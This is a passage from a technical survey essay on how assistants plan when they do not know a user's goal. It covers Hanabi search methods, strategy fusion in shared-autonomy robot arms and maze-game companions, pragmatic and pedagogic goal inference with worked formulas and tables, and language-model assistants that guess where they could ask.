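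The penalty also kept the search closer to human play. The imitation policy predicted about 64% of people's moves, ordinary search predicted 25%, and search with $\lambda = 0.5$ predicted 56%. At $\lambda = 10$, the search predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did and still scored higher than it, with 21.98 for two searchers.

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, showed that the players' expected score cannot fall in this kind of search if the blueprint gives every action a nonzero probability and all players simultaneously make small enough changes. The players don't need to reconstruct each other's searches. The resulting program scored 24.62 at about 2 seconds per move, while shared SPARTA took 450 seconds per move to score 24.61.

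In a version with seven-card hands and four hint tokens, shared SPARTA has too many possibilities to list. Sokota and colleagues' program scored 24.28 in this version, compared with 24.18 for the best earlier method. They also found that overly large changes to the blueprint reduced the benefit and could make play worse than the blueprint itself, because the players' beliefs no longer matched what their partners were doing.

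### Playing with people and language models

SPARTA assumes that each player knows the other's policy exactly. Lerer and colleagues consider this reasonable for self-driving cars made by one company or robots working together in a factory, but a person's policy is much harder to know. A person may make a move to which the model gives zero probability, which can leave SPARTA's exact list of possible hands empty. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) uses a neural network to predict the hidden cards instead. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that the network can often still make sensible predictions when a partner does something unexpected.

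Hu and colleagues also note that a program trained to be the best possible partner for a model of human play may learn to exploit the model's poorly defined responses to unfamiliar moves. Real people then find the program's moves confusing, and may change how they play or even quit. The researchers' alternative keeps both training and search close to human play. It did better than human experts when paired with a varied group of strangers, and better than the conventional approach when experts played repeatedly with both programs.

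Language models also need to track what a partner knows, even though they have no explicit blueprint. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in games with two to five players. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points. When the researchers left out what each partner had learned about their own cards, the models gave hints that repeated what partners already knew. This is the reverse of information leakage, where the simulated partner knows too much.

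When Ramesh and colleagues paired different language models, the team's score was reliably between the scores each model achieved with copies of itself. Specialized Hanabi programs often do much worse with unfamiliar partners because they have learned conventions that those partners don't know. The language models were weaker players, but they seem to have relied less on such private conventions.

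### The same errors in an assistant

Suppose an assistant reads an email saying that the user's 3 p.m. meeting has moved to 2 p.m. The user hasn't seen the email. If the assistant plans with a simulated user who knows everything the assistant knows, that user arrives at 2 p.m. whether or not the assistant passes on the news. Telling the user seems to interrupt them for no benefit, so the assistant says nothing and the real user arrives an hour late. The assistant can see the value of telling them only if it chooses the simulated user's actions based on what the real user has seen.

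An assistant can also cause confusion by changing its habits. Suppose it has always asked a question when a request was unclear. Its users have learned to leave out details and to assume that it has understood if it doesn't ask anything. A new version then starts guessing because this often saves time. It treats a missing detail as a sign that the user has no preference, when the user meant "ask me if this matters". Because the assistant didn't ask, the user sees no reason to check the result.

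Each guess may look worthwhile if the assistant assumes that users will catch its mistakes as before, but they have stopped looking for the mistakes that its questions used to prevent. We can't infer how much this would matter from the 9-point loss in Hanabi, since people are probably more forgiving than a program that rules out every possibility that doesn't fit.

Shared search is impractical here because a user can't rerun an assistant's calculations for everything the assistant might have known. Instead, the assistant can keep to its old habits unless a change brings a large benefit, or it can tell users that it will no longer ask before choosing a format, so that they can specify one in the request.

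## Strategy fusion in robots and game characters that assist people

Some robot arms and video-game companions use determinized planning to help people whose goals they don't know. Strategy fusion should make them choose badly if three premises hold, as they do in the example of the sales figures:

1. The assistant scores each action by the best continuation for each possible goal.
2. At some later point, different goals call for different continuations, and the assistant gets there knowing no more than it does now.
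3. The assistant could instead ask a question or take a step it can undo, at a moderate cost.

The first premise depends on the algorithm, and the other two depend on the task. The best-studied systems satisfy the first, but researchers have mostly tested them on tasks where the person's goal becomes clear in time or a wrong guess does little harm.

### How a robot arm averages over goals

In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot and the robot adds movements of its own. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot arm that helps a user reach one of several objects without being told which. At each moment, the robot computes the cost of reaching each object as if the user had let go of the joystick, and averages these costs, weighted by how likely it believes each object is to be the user's goal. It moves in the direction that lowers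 this average fastest, and adds the movement the user's input calls for.

When the hand is far from every object, each moment of travel costs the same, so the cost of reaching an object is proportional to its distance. The robot's own movement is then a sum of pulls:

$$a \propto \sum_g b(g)\, n_g(x)$$

Here $n_g(x)$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the hand's position $x$ to object $g$. Suppose two objects lie in opposite directions, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The pulls partly cancel, and the hand moves toward the more likely object at half strength. If the odds are even, the hand stays where it is. If both objects lie straight ahead, the pulls add up and the hand moves forward at full strength, even if the robot doesn't know at all which one the user wants.

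When an object has several good grasps, the robot uses the lowest of their costs. This causes no strategy fusion, because the robot can see all the grasps and the user will accept any of them. Strategy fusion arises when the robot computes the cost of reaching each object as if it knew that the user wanted that object. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting system "never tries to gather information".

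### What the user studies measured

The 2015 study had 10 participants, all with experience in robotics. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with hindsight optimization and once with a predict-then-act method. The predict-then-act robot contributed more as the hand approached an object. With hindsight optimization, participants were significantly faster and used the joysticks less, but they felt less in control, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants rated their preference 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-act) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), but the difference from a neutral 4 was not statistically significant.

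Javdani and colleagues reported two more studies in 2017. In one, 23 people tried to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by the robot arm. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people steering without help had to keep switching modes. Each person tried each of four methods five times: hindsight optimization, predict-then-act, the joystick alone, and a fully autonomous robot that chose a bite itself.

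Participants succeeded more often and were faster with hindsight optimization than with predict-then-act or the joystick alone. An attempt with hindsight optimization took 18.5 seconds on average, while the predict-then-act robot needed 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start helping. This time participants ranked hindsight optimization above predict-then-act. The autonomous robot was the fastest, but one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

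In the other study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes, trying to avoid whichever box the person would use next. The robot's hand never came within 8 centimeters of the person's with hindsight optimization, but it was that close 0.44% of the time with predict-then-act. People also waited less with hindsight optimization than with a robot that stamped in a fixed order, 0.46 seconds versus 1.62. But the whole job took longer with hindsight optimization, at 65.9 seconds, versus 60.6 for predict-then-act and 58.6 for the fixed order.

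These results are good evidence that a robot should average over a person's possible goals instead of waiting until it can guess the goal confidently. They can't show how much strategy fusion hurts performance, because no participant worked with a robot that planned actions to gain information.

The tasks also didn't require the robot to commit itself. In the grasping study, the user pressed the button that closed the hand, and in the feeding study, the user gave the command to spear the food. So the robot could hover near the wrong object but couldn't pick it up without the user. The stamping robot acted alone, but every box needed a stamp, so a wrong guess affected only the order of the work and the risk of getting in the person's way.

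### When ordinary input is enough

Javdani and colleagues' defense of the method, introduced earlier, is that users provide input all the time anyway and find questions frustrating. The sales figures example gives a way to test both parts. There, going ahead was worth $5 + 5q$ points at even odds, where $q$ is the probability that the user reveals the goal in time, and it beat a question that cost 1 point only when $q$ exceeded 0.8. If the question costs $c$ points, going ahead is better when

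$$5 + 5q > 10 - c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 1 - \frac{c}{5}$$

The threshold falls to 0.4 when an irritating question carries a 3-point penalty, and asking is never worthwhile when the penalty exceeds 5 points. So the two parts of the defense support each other, because as questions become more annoying, people's ordinary input has to reveal less.

The probability $q$ depends on how many chances the user has to reveal the goal before the assistant must choose. If each chance works 10% of the time, independently of the others, then after $n$ chances

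$$q = 1 - 0.9^n$$

which first exceeds 0.8 at the 16th. A person guiding a robot arm may well correct its course often enough. A person who sends one message and boards a plane does not.

The feeding study suggests that the robot benefited from a first step shared by all the goals, as well as from frequent input. The predict-then-act robot was too unsure to help 69% of the time, so the input was not revealing the goal quickly. This mattered little to hindsight optimization because every bite began with turning the fork to point downward. Many participants gave little input until the robot had brought the fork close to all the food, and then steered toward the bite they wanted. If the robot had needed to choose a bite in the first few seconds, $q$ would probably have been low.

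The studies provide less support for the claim that questions annoy people. Javdani and colleagues cite earlier research for it, but none of their robots asked anything. Except when the autonomous robot was choosing, participants in the feeding study said aloud which bite they wanted so that the researchers could tell whether they had succeeded. A robot that could understand speech would have had the goal from the start.

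The researchers' argument is stronger for tasks where people can't easily describe their goal, such as choosing the exact spot to set an object down. A robot arm that can't talk would also have to gather information by moving. It would move its hand to a place where people with different goals would push the joystick in clearly different directions, which could mean working against the user.

### Getting stuck at the wrong bottle

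In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched automatically for situations in which hindsight optimization fails. Their program placed two or three bottles on a simulated table and generated a simulated user's path toward one of them. It sorted the results by conditions such as the distance between the bottles and the noise in the steering. For each combination of conditions, it kept the case in which the robot took longest, then made small changes to these cases to find worse ones. Each search tried 10,000 cases, with a limit of 10 seconds per case.

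In some failures, unsurprisingly, the user steered erratically and the robot went to the wrong bottle and stayed there. But the robot also failed when the user steered almost perfectly toward a bottle that stood closely behind the other. It stopped at the front bottle and got stuck. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real robot arm.

They traced both failures to the way the robot infers the goal. Javdani and colleagues had noticed that people slow down near an object to line up the hand, so their model makes each moment near the desired object cheaper. The cost per moment is $\alpha$ when the hand is farther than $\delta$ from the object, and $\alpha d/\delta$ when it is at a smaller distance $d$. In their model, the probability that the user gives no input at a given moment is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. Each such moment near the front bottle therefore multiplies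 the odds of that bottle, relative to one farther than $\delta$ away, by

$$e^{\alpha(1 - d/\delta)}$$

The robot updates its belief 50 times a second. If the exponent is 0.1, one second without input multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 150. The update excludes the robot's own movements but still uses the hand's position, which the robot helped determine.

The simulated user's input also grew weaker as the hand approached each point on the planned path, so the robot's high-confidence pull toward the front bottle could cancel it. Pushing the joystick all the way would have freed the hand, but the user would have had to work against the robot's pull.

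Both failures came from a wrong belief. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the lower cost near objects but kept the same planning method, the robot reached the right bottle in both examples. With the original model of the user, even a perfect belief-space planner would have become sure of the front bottle and stayed there.

Strategy fusion may still have contributed slightly when the bottles were in line. Approaching from the side would have made it easier to tell which bottle the user was steering toward, but hindsight optimization ignores that benefit. The search was not designed to measure this effect. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest shortening the distance at which the cost starts to fall if objects are close together, penalizing actions that make the robot very confident, and allowing for users who change their minds. The first and last would change how the robot forms its belief,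 but none would make it account for what it will know later when planning.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also tested a method that averages the user's and the robot's movements. If the user steers left around an obstacle and the robot steers right, the averaged movement can go straight into it. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions in the test, because the robot's policy alone determined the movement and the user's input served only as evidence of their intention.

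### Help that the user can refuse

The shortcut can be exactly right when wrong help does no harm. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) analyze a restricted version of their hidden-goal model in which the assistant offers help before each of the user's actions, such as opening a door or suggesting a quicker way to reach a folder. If the offer suits the user's goal, the user accepts it and the assistant earns a point. Otherwise, the user ignores it and loses nothing.

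A simple rule works well here. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Fern and colleagues prove that the expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the initial belief:

$$-\sum_g b(g) \log_2 b(g)$$

The proof shows that every rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. A rejection rules out all the goals that the offered action suited. If these made up at least half of the probability, at most half is left. If they made up less than half, the goals suited by the user's chosen action also made up less than half, because the assistant offers the action that suits the largest share. Only goals suited by the user's action remain, so less than half is left. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most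 10 wrong suggestions, however long the task is.

Determinized planning follows the same rule if each goal allows only one acceptable action in each situation. It evaluates later offers as if the assistant knew the goal, so it expects them all to be accepted whatever the assistant offers now. Only the chance of immediate acceptance then affects the choice. Fern and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal in this case. Determinized planning overestimates the value of every offer by the same amount, so it still picks the best one.

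This guarantee depends on the user being free to refuse. A wrong offer doesn't commit the assistant to anything, and the user's reaction provides the same kind of information as an answer to a question. The guarantee doesn't apply to an assistant that heats the wrong appliance or finishes a report in the wrong format.

Fern and colleagues argue that users will often reveal their goals quickly in the general model, in which help can do harm. Their proof that the problem is hard relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late, which they consider unrealistic. In their experiments, adding a search over future steps to a short-sighted rule improved results only slightly and required much more computation. However, none of the assistants could ask questions. Fern and colleagues expected a little lookahead to be enough to handle questions, but experiments with game characters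 show that looking one step ahead can fail.

### Companions in maze games

*CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) describes a computer-controlled dog that helps a human player hunt three ghosts in a maze. Only the human can shoot ghosts, and the dog's job is to cut off their escape. The program solves a separate game for each ghost, in which the human and the dog cooperate perfectly to catch only that ghost. It then averages the values from these games, weighting each by the estimated probability that the human is chasing that ghost. These estimates assume a 20% chance at each step that the human switches to another ghost.

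Twenty graduate students played five levels twice each. The program controlled the dog in one game and an expert from the research team controlled it in the other, and the students didn't know which was which. On the first three levels, they rated the program at least as good as the expert more than half the time. On the fifth and largest level, games with the program took 4.3% longer than games with the expert.

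The program had more trouble on the fourth level, where one path could lead the human to any of the three ghosts. The dog had to choose a position before the human's movements gave any sign of the target, and strategy fusion can cause errors in that situation. But the dog couldn't ask which ghost the human was after, and the expert may have been better at reading the human's movements. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the confusion to the dog's initial belief that all three ghosts were equally likely targets. Their experiment can't show whether the dog planned badly or was slow to infer the human's goal.

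To address such situations, *POMCoP*, by Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, gives game companions a planner that accounts for how each action will change their beliefs. A companion can then act to reveal the human's intentions or to hedge against its uncertainty about them.

Macindoe (2013), in *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems*, also compared QMDP directly with companions that could ask questions. In his game Cops and Robbers, two police officers must corner a robber in a maze, and some doors open in only one direction. The human chooses which robber to chase, and the companion has to work out which one it is. Macindoe tested four ways of choosing the companion's actions:

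- The *most-likely-goal* companion helps to chase the likeliest robber.
- The *QMDP* companion averages over all the robbers.
- The *entropy* companion acts to reduce its uncertainty, for instance by asking, when its belief is divided between robbers that call for different moves.
- The *lookahead* companion considers how its next action will change its belief.

Each companion played 1,000 games on each map with a simulated human that took the shortest path to one robber, moved at random 10% of the time, and usually answered questions truthfully.

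On a map without doors, the companions could easily reverse a mistake, and they performed about equally well. The most-likely-goal companion was slightly worse because it committed to a goal too early. The entropy companion asked just over one question per game and tied for the best result, even though asking and hearing the answer took two turns. However, its questions gave it no clear advantage over QMDP.

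The second map had one-way doors that could trap a companion on the wrong side. QMDP often did well here by choosing moves that kept several robbers within reach. Going through a door is an immediate action, so QMDP correctly includes the harm it would do if the human wanted another robber. QMDP values staying in the middle as if the target will be clear on the next turn. This bias toward delay was useful here because the simulated human usually moved straight toward the target, which made the assumption nearly true.

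The companions that asked questions also had problems. The entropy companion misinterpreted some of the human's random moves and asked about the target when the next few moves would have revealed it. The lookahead companion could get stuck at the door to the blue robber. It predicted that going through would be disastrous if the human wanted a different robber, so it asked, but the answer never made it certain enough to go through, and it asked again. Because it looked only one step ahead, it could not predict that it would keep asking forever. It also assumed a 10% chance on every turn that the human would choose a target again, which the simulated human never did. This assumption may have helped keep it uncertain.

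All four companions did badly on this map when the human was chasing the yellow robber. They expected the human to approach from the other side, but the simulated human followed them through the door. This error in the model of the human makes the scores harder to use as a measure of planning quality.

On the third map, the human's moves could not reveal the target for at least six steps, so a companion could learn the target sooner by asking than by waiting. The entropy companion always asked first. If the answer was the red robber, it could prepare an earlier capture, which gave it an advantage over the other three companions, which performed similarly to one another. Of the three maps, this one most closely represents the choice between asking and going ahead without asking, and Macindoe found that asking helped with only one of its robbers.

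## Non-locality when users signal their goals through actions

The robot arms and maze companions interpret a user's movements as those of someone pursuing a goal alone. But a user who knows that the assistant is trying to infer the goal may choose actions partly to reveal it. Such a user is *pedagogic*, and an assistant that takes this into account when interpreting the user's actions is *pragmatic*. A *literal* user acts as if alone, and a *literal* assistant assumes that the user does so.

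*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) gives an example in which a user wants soup but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the user does nothing. A literal robot fails to infer the goal from this. A pragmatic robot infers that the user wants soup, because a user who wanted salad would have added spinach. Waiting changes nothing in the kitchen, so it is informative only because of what the user would have done with the other goal.

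### Where other goals enter the belief update

Let $Q(b,u;g)$ be the result that the team can expect if the robot's belief is $b$ and the user wants $g$ and takes action $u$. (The visible state and the robot's present action are left out to keep the notation short.) Fisac and colleagues assume that users choose better actions more often, with a reliability $\beta$:

$$P(u \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(b,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(b,u';g)}}, \qquad b'(g) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\, b(g')}$$

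The second formula is Bayes' rule, as in the kitchen example with the flour and milk, but $Q$ now includes the robot's later help, which depends on its new belief $b'$. The belief update and the values therefore depend on each other, and Fisac and colleagues look for a solution in which the two are consistent.

To interpret the wait, the robot needs to know the value of adding spinach when the user wants salad, even though the user did not add spinach and does not want salad. That value depends on how the robot would have responded to the spinach. If the robot would have ignored it, a user who wanted salad would have had less reason to add it, and the wait would be weaker evidence for soup.

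This matches the definition of non-locality, because the right response to the wait depends on parts of the game that can't be reached after it. The label is an interpretation, though, since neither Fisac and colleagues nor Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the word. The closest formal statement comes from work on Hanabi, where conventions create the same dependence. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) notes that how the players' shared belief changes depends on "counterfactual actions", those the player would have taken with different private information. In an assistance game, the private information is the goal, as in the letter example.

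### Planning for the user and the assistant together

Fisac and colleagues compared the two kinds of team in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. The robot started with no idea which recipe the user wanted. The table shows how often each kind of team cooked the right recipe.

| User's reliability | Literal user and robot | Pedagogic user and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
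| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

These results assume that the user and the robot interpret signals in the same way. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several consistent solutions. A user could press a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button for a red one, but the reverse code would work equally well if both expected it. People tend to settle on the more obvious code, but the mathematics does not identify which one that is.

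Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such solutions much faster to compute. The standard method searches through the imaginary coordinator's sets of instructions. Their planner instead considers the robot's plans, each of which specifies a response to every possible user action. Since the user knows the goal, the planner can directly calculate the user's best action under each plan. With five user actions and ten goals, each planning step takes nearly ten million times less computation.

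The new method finds the same optimal solution as before, and it also works for users who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on the values of their actions. With three recipes and two ingredients, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one took less than half a second even with six.

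The new method avoids non-locality because it plans the robot's response to every user action before the user acts. In one problem it solves, a user wants either a sandwich (one unit of meat and two of bread) or soup (one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes). The robot starts with meat. A pedagogic user who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits, because soup also needs bread and adding it could confuse the robot. Waiting need not delay the meal, since two cooks can prepare four units in two turns and a sandwich needs only three.

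### A ceiling on what a literal assistant can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider even this faster method too slow for planning during an interaction. They therefore look for games in which a short chain of reasoning is enough. The chain has four levels:

- H0 is a literal user, who pursues the goal as if alone.
- R1 is a literal robot, which updates its belief as if the user were H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic user, who predicts R1's response to each possible action and favors the actions that lead to the best results.
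- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which updates its belief as if the user were H2.

Only R3 acts in the real world, after simulating the other three. R1 and R3 score their possible responses with the two-player version of QMDP introduced earlier, which assumes the goal becomes known after the current step. They interpret the user's action differently.

R1 can fail to learn the goal even from a user who never makes mistakes. Suppose there are two possible goals, and every action that is best for the true goal is also among the best for the other one. The true goal has $k$ best actions and the rival has $m$, which is at least as many. A perfectly rational H0 chooses at random among the best actions, so a particular one has probability $1/k$ under the true goal and $1/m$ under the rival. If R1 initially believes in the true goal with probability $b$, Bayes' rule gives

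$$b' = \frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m} = \frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

This limit on the robot's belief is below 1 unless the robot was already certain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling, because making the user more rational cannot raise the belief any further. In the sandwich example, a literal user who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread ($k = 2$), while one who wants soup may start with any of the three ingredients ($m = 3$). Seeing bread therefore raises the robot's belief in the sandwich only from 0.5 to 0.6.

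Their main example is a building task in which the user and the robot take turns placing blocks. After two turns, one block stands on top of another, and each player has one block left to place. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point, and each incorrect block loses one.

Suppose the user wants the low shape. The only sensible move is to place a block at the side, but a user who wants the tall shape might also start there. With $k = 1$ and $m = 2$, the robot's belief in the low shape becomes

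$$b' = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ was below one third, this is below one half, so the robot places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the user places a block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that the user wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Either way, the user can't prevent the wrong result. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the robot as incorrigible in the short term, although it started with only an ordinary lean toward one goal.

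### How signalling removes the ceiling

Suppose the robot's initial belief in the low shape is 0.2. A block at the side raises it to one third, and a block on top lowers it to zero. H2 assumes that R1 usually picks the better response but sometimes makes mistakes. If a response worth one point more is $e$ times as likely (about 2.7 times), R1 places its block at the side 34% of the time after the user does, and on top 12% of the time after the user does. The formulas of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac then give the user these expected scores:

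| User's block | User wants the low shape | User wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Placing a block on top is now the better move for a user who wants the tall shape, because it removes R1's uncertainty, while a user who wants the low shape does better by placing one at the side. R3 works this out and interprets a block at the side as a request for the low shape. If the players are perfectly rational, this signaling works from any initial belief between 0 and 1.

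The two actions were equally good for the tall shape when the user ignored the robot. H2 prefers one of them only because the robot might make a mistake. Otherwise, R1 would complete the tall shape after either action.

When the robot starts nearly certain of the wrong goal, the difference that breaks the tie becomes very small. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method without human participants, by computing the robots' beliefs for different starting beliefs and levels of rationality. The table uses their formulas, with the same mistake rate for R1. The last column shows how reliable the user must be before R3 considers the low shape more likely than the tall one.

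| Initial belief in the low shape | R1's ceiling | Reliability $\beta$ needed for R3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 10.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 267 |

In the last row, a user who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 points by placing a block on top. With $\beta = 5$, such a user would place it there just 52% of the time, so R3 could infer little from a block at the side. The robot can avoid this problem by treating the side and the top as fixed signals for the two shapes. Users then gain 2 points by following this code, but only if they know it.

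### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning is optimal if the game meets two conditions. First, none of H2's actions can be best for more than one goal. Second, the team must be able to do as well when H2 signals the goal as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call such games *action-separable*.

The proof uses the fact that no team can do better than one whose robot already knows the goal. In an action-separable game, the user's first action reveals the goal to R3 without lowering the score, so the team reaches this upper limit whichever goal the user has. Neither player can then improve the score by changing strategy.

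This also makes the QMDP-style approximation exact, because the user's action reveals the goal before the robot has to respond. But QMDP values alone are not enough. In the building task, R1 uses the same values as R3 but builds the wrong shape because it misinterprets the user's action.

Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the two conditions before using the solution:

1. For each user action, calculate R1's new belief and how it would probably respond.
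2. For each goal, find the user actions with the best expected results given those responses.
3. Stop if the same action is best for two goals, or if a signal would lower the best score the team can reach.
4. Otherwise, treat each of these actions as a signal for its goal and respond as if the goal were known.

The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The check in step 3 matters because two goals can have the same most informative action. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) identifies this weakness in the earlier method of Fisac and colleagues.

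A game with more possible goals than user actions cannot pass the check, because at least two goals would have to share a signal. The building task has two goals and two relevant actions, so it is about as simple as such a game can be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games that need several signals for future work. The method also can't help an assistant that must act after its user has left, since there are no further user actions to interpret.

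In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024) avoid the chain of reasoning altogether. They model a user who makes a joint plan for both players and may describe part of it in words. The assistant infers the plan from the user's words and actions, then chooses its actions with QMDP. Like Javdani and colleagues, they exclude the assistant's actions from the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that has not yet moved could conclude that the user has a goal that requires no help.

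### What happens if users are literal

People seem to signal their goals when asked to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 conference paper posted online in 2026, Ho, Littman and colleagues had 59 people move through a grid toward one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the route could be informative, those showing a partner took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

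Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a pragmatic and a literal virtual robot. The pragmatic robot's advantage was not quite statistically significant across all tasks, but it was significant when there were five possible recipes. Ten participants preferred the pragmatic robot. But the researchers had told them which robot expected to be taught, so the study can't show what happens when users don't know how the robot will interpret them.

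Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a literal robot is the safer choice when its designers don't know how users will behave. They prove that in any game with a shared payoff, the four possible teams rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. A pragmatic robot with a pedagogic user
2. A literal robot with a pedagogic user
3. A literal robot with a literal user
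4. A pragmatic robot with a literal user

The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic user, so that team does at least as well as a pedagogic user with a literal robot. With a literal robot, a pedagogic user does at least as well as a literal user. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal user, so a literal user with a pragmatic robot does no better than any of the other three teams.

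The building task illustrates the ranking. If the robot's belief of 0.2 in the low shape matches how often users want it, perfectly rational users would earn these average scores:

| | Literal users | Pedagogic users |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A literal user who wants the tall shape places a block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot wrongly interprets this as a request for the low shape. In this example, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of the users are pedagogic. The ranking shows which mismatch is worse, but which robot to build depends on the mix of users.

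Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from another experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people had moved through a grid with tiles of three colors, and each color could either be safe or lose them points. Half of them (the literal group) just collected points, while the other half (the teaching group) knew that a learner would watch their route. The robots had to infer from each route which colors were safe. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the teaching group. But even with the teaching group, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though this difference was not statistically significant.

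In simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the model predicted, the pragmatic robot outperformed the literal robot, so the real teachers must have differed from the model. Some may not have been teaching much. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those in the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. That was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

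Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's routes more accurately did not help. Milli and Dragan explain that inferring a goal from an action requires knowing how much more likely the action is under one goal than another, and a model can predict actions well overall while getting these comparisons wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, tiny errors in a model of the user can cause large errors in the inferred goal. In its experiments, however, the inferred goals consistently became more accurate as the model came closer to real behavior.

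Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the user does than a literal one, even if its model of the user is wrong, and so gives the user more control over the result. In the building task, a user can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by choosing the right action, while the literal robot builds the tall shape whatever the user does. They focus on whether the user can correct the robot rather than how accurately it infers the goal, and do not explain why the pragmatic robot did no better with real teachers.

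That control is most valuable when the robot's initial belief is wrong. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a user wanting the low shape, but half of its users want it. The literal robot scores 1 point on average. The pragmatic robot scores 1.5 even if every user is literal, because everyone who wants the low shape gets it. So the objection is strongest when the robot has a good estimate of what users want but a poor model of how they signal, and the reply is strongest in the opposite case.

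Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach rather than more pragmatic. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, the user's behavior mattered more than the robot's model of it. Perfectly rational pedagogic users succeeded every time with three of the four robots tested, including a literal one. Perfectly rational literal users succeeded 67% to 74% of the time, depending on the robot.

Teaching well requires knowing what the robot already believes. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, found in simulations that a teacher with this knowledge needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own questions. The advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore had the robot tell each teacher something it had already learned, chosen to correct the teacher's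 likely misconceptions. In a study with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated teacher, these statements brought the robot's final belief closer to the true goal than no statements or a plain summary of its belief did. In the rounds taught by people, these statements helped more than no statements but not more than the summary.

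## Language-model assistants that guess instead of asking

Most language-model assistants reply to a request without calculating how good an action would be for each possible goal. When such an assistant delivers slides to a user who wanted a spreadsheet, the mistake looks like strategy fusion, but it can have other causes. Training may have rewarded answers more than questions, or the model may have failed to detect the ambiguity.

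### Three kinds of assistant

A *direct model* replies without explicit search. It can't commit strategy fusion in the strict sense, because strategy fusion is an error in how a planner values its later choices. A model that reasons in text before replying might reason like a faulty planner, for example by assuming that the right format will become clear later, but its final answer alone wouldn't show this.

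A *goal-averaging planner* uses determinized planning. One example is Tan and colleagues' assistant, in which a language model judges how well a possible plan explains the user's words. In a puzzle where the user wants one of four gems behind locked doors, the other methods they tested needed 26% to 68% more steps than the assistant. But the assistant had no way to ask questions, so the experiment couldn't measure how much undervaluing them hurts performance. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that asking would require belief-space planning, which predicts how the assistant's belief will change and makes each later choice depend on what it will know by then.

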